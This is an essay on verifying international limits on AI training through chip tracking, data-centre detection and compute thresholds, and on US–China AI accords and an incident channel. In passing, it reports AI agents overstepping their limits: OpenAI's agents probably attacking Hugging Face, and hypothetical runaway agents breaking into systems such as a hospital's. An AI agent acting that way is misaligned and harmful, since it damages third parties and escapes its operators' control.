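New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make the key parts. ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. TSMC dominates both making the processors and packaging them with their memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips.

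Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and installation. Governments could also stop production at any factory that refused monitoring.

Timing how quickly chips respond to signals from servers around the world could later help to verify where the chips are. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if a signal's round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 300 km from the server. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against the most capable governments.

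Some chips might still go missing on the way to a monitored site, and a small loss matters more when a forbidden training run needs fewer chips. A secret chip factory is a less immediate concern. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could hide one that makes frontier AI chips today. Hiding a factory might become possible if simpler chips were enough for dangerous training, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

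The same analysis doesn't explain how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, or why the companies and governments that control the supply chain would agree to constant inspection.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. But there are already many chips to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Epoch AI matched just 15% of the total to a known site, although it looked only for large data centres.

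Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even if no one is hiding those chips, governments would find that hard to prove.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one open study, a computer program recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious and suggest that a search for secret sites might work if it only had to find those with more than 50,000 chips.

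Electricity records are another clue, but they too are less useful for small sites. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Many hospitals, factories and warehouses use as much power as the smaller ones.

People may notice violations that satellites miss. If each worker on a secret project had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody did would be 87% for a project of 100 people but only 33% for a project of 20. In reality the chances aren't independent, because a government that can frighten one worker into silence can usually frighten the others. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for over 15 years despite its huge staff. Whistleblower programmes are still worth starting early, since they don't depend on new technology and can reveal any kind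 of violation.

Deliberate concealment would make every kind of search less reliable, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose the part of the system where inspectors are least likely to catch it. Under a low limit on training, a cheater would probably use undeclared chips, so governments might not catch it even if they monitored all the declared chips perfectly.

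### How long a limit lasts

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would take about 950 H100s for a month. They would use roughly 1 megawatt, a tenth of the power use of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. The chip count assumes that an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its ordinary precision for AI training and that the run makes good use of 40% of that, which gives a little over 10²¹ useful operations per chip in a month.

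Better algorithms will reduce these numbers. The table shows what it would take two years from now to match the capability that requires 10²⁴ FLOP today. It uses the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite and two hypothetical faster rates. The last column is for 16 H100s, the most the draft would allow outside monitored sites.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computation needed after two years | H100s needed for a one-month run | Time needed with 16 H100s |
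|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ FLOP | 950 | 5 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 106 | 6.6 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 26 | 7 weeks |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 4 | 1 week |

Even at the slowest of these rates of progress, a run that would have taken five years on an unmonitored cluster would take less than seven months. The 128-chip groups that Scher and Thiergart suggest would no longer prevent it either, since a single group could do the run in less than a month. At the fastest rate, the run would take less than 10²² FLOP, so the draft's original rules would let anyone do it without permission. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits and extending monitoring to smaller clusters.

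A higher limit is easier to check at first. A month-long run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 950,000 H100s and almost a gigawatt of power, which would be hard to miss. But the same capability would need only 10,000 H100s after about four years if efficiency tripled annually, two and a half years if it rose sixfold, or 20 months if it rose sixteenfold. Faster chips that use less power would shorten these periods. Part of the reason a higher limit is easier to verify is that it forbids less, so developers can legally build more capable systems.

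Baker and colleagues conclude that governments probably can't indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, a capability that requires 10²⁴ FLOP today would take one H100 about 12 hours. Baker and colleagues think verification should give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before others can build them. This aim suits an agreement meant to last a few years better than one meant to postpone superintelligence for decades.

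Progress might slow under an agreement because developers would lose many of the large experiments that help them improve their algorithms, and limits on research could slow it further. But even if efficiency rose by only 50% a year, after two years a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run with about 420 H100s running for a month. A long halt would therefore depend heavily on restrictions on research, which are harder to verify than limits on chips because a few people can do some research with very little equipment.

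### How much detection is enough

Governments don't need to be certain that they would catch every violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government might accept 90% confidence that its rival is complying. That would be more than enough in a trust dilemma where restraint requires two-thirds confidence. But if cheating could bring a decisive advantage, a government might cheat despite a high risk of being caught, and its rival would want greater confidence.

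The other government also has to discover the violation early enough to stop the violator from benefiting. Suppose a secret project takes 12 months, inspectors have a 15% chance of discovering it each month, and the other government needs two months to respond. Inspectors then have ten months to find the project in time, and an 80% chance of doing so. If better algorithms shorten the project to three months, inspectors have only one month and their chance falls to 15%, which may be too low to deter cheating even though they are as good at their jobs as before.

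Inspections that catch a training run only after it has finished may come too late, because the owner may already have used or copied the model. Shavit suggests setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the real limit and checking chips continuously, so that inspectors can find a run while it is still going. Halving the threshold would roughly double the number of chips they have to check.

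Slowing down cheating also gives inspectors more time. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. A month-long run would then take over eight years, and somebody would be much more likely to notice it.

Using several methods helps if they don't all fail for the same reason. Two independent methods, each with a 15% monthly chance of discovering a violation, would have a combined chance of 28%. Power meters and whistleblowers are a good combination because someone who defeats the meters still has to keep the staff quiet.

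More monitoring also produces more false alarms. Suppose one of 1,000 sites is cheating, and a test catches 90% of cheats but wrongly flags 1% of honest sites. It will flag about ten honest sites and probably the cheating one. A government that treated every alarm as proof would usually accuse an innocent site, and might abandon the agreement over a faulty sensor. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest first asking for an explanation, then inspecting more closely and, if doubts remain, temporarily shutting down the suspected chips.

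## The accords made so far, and what they commit their parties to

The AI accords that governments have made so far need little verification, because almost none of them limits anything an inspector could measure. Some are declarations of shared concern. Others are confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance warnings, which lower the risk that one state will misread another but do not limit what either can build.

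| Accord | Who joined | Binding? | What it limits | How anyone could check | Fear it might lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No | Nothing | Nothing to check | Loss of control and misuse, slightly |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The US, UK and EU signed, China didn't | Yes, for those that ratify it | Uses of AI that violate rights, but not in defence | The parties' own reports | Abuse by one's own government |
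| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | US and China | No | AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons | No agreed method | A nuclear war started by a machine |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | No | Nothing | Nothing to check | Missing out on AI's benefits |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US and China | Apparently not | Nothing | Each side would see whether the other used it | An accident that looks like an attack |
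| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | US and China | Apparently not, and unwritten | Perhaps fully automated military operations | No agreed method | A machine that starts or widens a war |
| Mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | The 128 parties to a UN weapons convention | The parties will decide later | Nothing yet | Undecided | Weapons that nobody controls |

None of these accords does much to reduce the fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead, which is the main reason the United States and China give for racing.

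### Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Governments there, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration committed them only to study the risks and keep talking.

Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out the point at which a model's risks become severe. Governments could later have set a limit by forbidding anything beyond that point. China attended but did not sign.

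At the Paris summit of February 2025, China and about 60 other signatories endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain complained that the statement said too little about national security and how global governance would work in practice.

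The United States returned in February 2026 to sign the New Delhi Declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives. At the same summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. This was consistent with supporting the declaration, which created no global governance.

The institutions set up around the summits probably mattered more than the declarations. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, and in 2026 their successors jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. Any agreement that depended on what a model can do would need testers like these, although China would want some of its own.

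The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. When the General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the panel's 40 members, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a framework to manage AI's risks, but he has no power to make states adopt one.

### A binding treaty that leaves out defence

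The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They must also assess risks, give people a way to complain, and report to the other parties on what they have done.

The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but a signature alone doesn't bind the country. China took no part in drafting it.

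Even if both countries ratified it, the treaty would hardly affect their rivalry. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still comply with international law. Most research and development is exempt until someone makes the system available for use. The treaty would therefore not cover a secret military project to build superintelligence.

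The treaty requires its parties to consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but each party decides for itself. The treaty's exemptions made it much easier to negotiate, but they also mean that the most legally ambitious accord on AI does not cover the systems rivals fear most.

### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more time trying to limit autonomous weapons than any other military use of AI. Once activated, such a weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike, so its operator may not know exactly what it will hit or when. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some of these weapons don't use AI, and that many military drones aren't autonomous because a person still chooses their targets.

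The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the parties met in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible new instrument but not on whether it should be binding.

The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The talks work by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked a treaty. Russia's objections over procedure had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week.

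Early on 21 November, the parties agreed to spend two more years on an instrument on autonomous weapons. The mandate is to "develop" the instrument because some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

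Nakamitsu is right that the parties had never before agreed to develop an instrument. But Guterres wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026, and the parties now have until 2028 to produce an instrument that may not be binding.

The supporters of a treaty could go ahead without the objectors. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reminded governments after the conference that in October 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Groups of willing states wrote the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions after talks under the same convention had disappointed them. The United States and Russia have joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make the weapons less respectable, but it would do little to reassure a country facing American or Russian ones.

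The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. States that accepted these rules would find it hard to check that others were following them. An inspector can count drones, but whether a drone needs permission to fire may depend on a software setting that its owner can change after the inspector leaves.

### How the United States and China came to agree on a channel

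President Biden and President Xi first discussed the dangers of AI at length in Woodside, California, in November 2023. American officials thought Xi was serious about wanting an emergency channel. The talks that followed in Switzerland in 2024 went badly.

Biden and Xi still reached their understanding on nuclear weapons in Peru that November. The White House said they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Under that wording, AI could still be used elsewhere in nuclear command and control, such as to process the warning data a president relies on. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the understanding was "a breaking of the seal". He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but found them uninterested until Mythos changed their minds in 2026.

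Trump visited Beijing that May. A senior American official said beforehand that the form of any AI channel was "yet to be determined", and the summit did not settle it. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the results on science and technology "almost unfruitful". According to a more hopeful commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, the meeting had moved AI into a more practical part of the two countries' strategic dialogue.

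The two governments reached the agreement at their next summit, in Washington in September. Each published its own version, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **The talks** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Their purpose** | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
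| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **The channel** | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The versions match in substance, though the Chinese version doesn't use the term "super intelligence", which the White House said both sides had accepted. In current American usage the word could cover a chatbot, so a treaty that limited "superintelligence" would need to define it much more carefully.

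Neither government promised to slow down, share its models or accept inspections. They also left unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel and what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

In a November speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had been launched and that the two countries "are establishing" the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He expected them to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange could be the most useful part of the dialogue, since two governments that test models the same way will find it easier to agree on which ones are dangerous. But they would have to be careful about what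 they shared, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid also contains instructions for building a model that can.

In mid-November the channel still wasn't working. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that Trump and Xi would try to bring it "closer to fruition" when they met in Shenzhen. It also quoted the investor Stephen Wu, who wanted to know whether the two sides had defined what counts as an incident and "who sits at each end". No written statement from Shenzhen is known to contain an answer to either question.

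### What an incident channel needs in order to work

The channel is meant for cases such as an American AI agent accidentally shutting down a Chinese hospital. Suppose Chinese officials at first see a 30% chance that the shutdown was deliberate. A denial would not change their estimate, but an attacker would rarely warn its victim during the attack. If an innocent government would send a prompt warning 80% of the time and an attacker only 10% of the time, a warning would lower the officials' estimate to about 5%.

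These numbers are invented, but they also show a danger. If China expected a warning and none came, its estimate would rise from 30% to 66%. When both sides trust a channel, silence looks suspicious, even if the other government is silent only because it doesn't know what has happened.

This could easily happen. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were probably behind it. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the US government would have had nothing to tell Beijing during that week.

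The two governments therefore need rules at home before the channel can be of much use. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said that each would have to make its companies report serious incidents. He told VOA that the governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other and technical staff to run the system. If the threshold is too low, officials will receive so many reports of minor break-ins that they may miss a serious one. If it is too high, companies and governments will spend the first hours of an incident arguing about whether it counts.

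Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

Secrecy is another obstacle. An engineer in Shanghai who wants to stop a runaway agent needs to know how it got in, but telling her may reveal an unknown flaw in widely used software or the abilities of an unreleased model. Triolo thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

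### The understanding that nobody wrote down

On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times quote the interview. Bessent described the agreement in three ways:

- people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes"
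- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- no "major military operation" should begin without a person being involved

The first promise, taken literally, would rule out most autonomous weapons. The last would allow an officer to launch an operation and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. Bessent didn't say what makes an operation "major" or what a person must do to be "involved".

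According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did publish a joint declaration in Shenzhen, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. Its four points concern UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. None mentions AI. Putin also said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

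Trump's account was vaguer. He said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and would work together on "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Both American accounts suggest that the two leaders reached some kind of understanding, but if China later denied the details, Washington would have no proof of them.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the idea but thinks it needs clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands. Otherwise commanders under pressure may simply follow the machine's recommendations. An officer who has to approve 100 strikes an hour has 36 seconds for each, so the machine would in effect be making the decisions, even though a person would be involved, as the understanding requires.

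Governments have some reason to keep this promise even without inspections, since no leader wants a machine to start a war by mistake. But they could be tempted to break it for the sake of speed. Liao says the Chinese armed forces have looked to AI for faster decisions as a way to gain an advantage, and in September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Each side could come to believe that the other had taken people out of the process, and neither could see inside the other's command posts to check.

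Earlier that year, at a February conference on military AI in Spain, the United States and China both declined to endorse a non-binding list of principles. The list included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, and 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it.

The US Congress could give the Shenzhen understanding some legal force in the United States. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills intended to preserve human judgment and accountability as the US military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November. Such a law would be stronger evidence of American intentions than an interview, because Chinese officials could read it and a later administration could not easily ignore it.

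### What each government says it wants

Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen, where he also called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. His position is more consistent than it sounds, because he objects to rules that would hold back American companies, especially rules written by an international body, and a hotline would not restrict companies or come from such a body. He told Fox News he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

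Bessent likewise said that the agreement on human control had "nothing to do with competition". When he announced the understanding in an interview, he said that the United States "must stay ahead", called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for AI-based attacks. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

China calls for global governance of AI but shows no interest in slowing down. These positions are consistent because the governance it proposes would give more countries access to AI and a say in its rules, while a freeze would keep Chinese companies behind American ones. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is part of this effort. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration had sought AI talks because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China formed partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing, at a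 conference in Shanghai in July. Asia Times (2026) reports that they also expected tighter American controls, which they thought would only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient.

The United States and China both favour rules that do not slow their own progress. The United States accepts warnings about accidents, and China accepts international institutions, but neither has offered to limit the training of its most capable models.

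Smaller states want different things from the United States and China. Many have asked for binding rules on autonomous weapons, which they are more likely to face than to build. They also want access to AI, and the UN gives them a vote on AI governance that they don't have in talks between Washington and Beijing. These aims can conflict. A country that hopes to run powerful open-weight models may not welcome a treaty that bans their release.

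### Whether small steps lead to limits

Optimists see the dialogue and the channel as a way to build the trust that limits would require. Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before something goes wrong. Governments that make their companies report incidents, and that compare their methods of testing models, will also have started to build what they would need to enforce a limit.

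The Cold War is only modest evidence for this view. The superpowers agreed on their hotline in 1963 and banned most nuclear tests soon after, but the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them into both steps, so the hotline may have had little to do with the test ban.

Sceptics worry that these measures will replace limits. Leaders can point to a dialogue when voters demand action, and officials can spend a decade on the wording of a mandate, as they have with autonomous weapons. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

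A confidence-building measure could even make restraint harder, because it makes racing safer. In the trust dilemma where a government values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a two-sided race at 2 and holding back alone at 0, it needs to be 67% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. If a channel prevents some accidents and so adds half a point to every outcome in which somebody races, the required trust rises to 80%. The channel would then bring the two sides closer to a limit only if it raised their trust in each other by more than that increase.

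A communication channel would still be very valuable if it stopped one accident from becoming a war. But its effect may be small, because the parties could use it to warn each other about a runaway agent but not to bring the agent back under control.

So far the summit declarations fit the sceptics' view better. In more than two years of summits after Bletchley, the declarations gained signatories but set no limits. It is too early to judge the US–China measures, which were only two months old in late November. A written version of the Shenzhen understanding would be a sign of progress, as would an agreed definition of an incident. The strongest sign would be each government requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents promptly. This would be a small burden and wouldn't slow anybody down, so a government that refused to do it would be unlikely to accept a limit on training.
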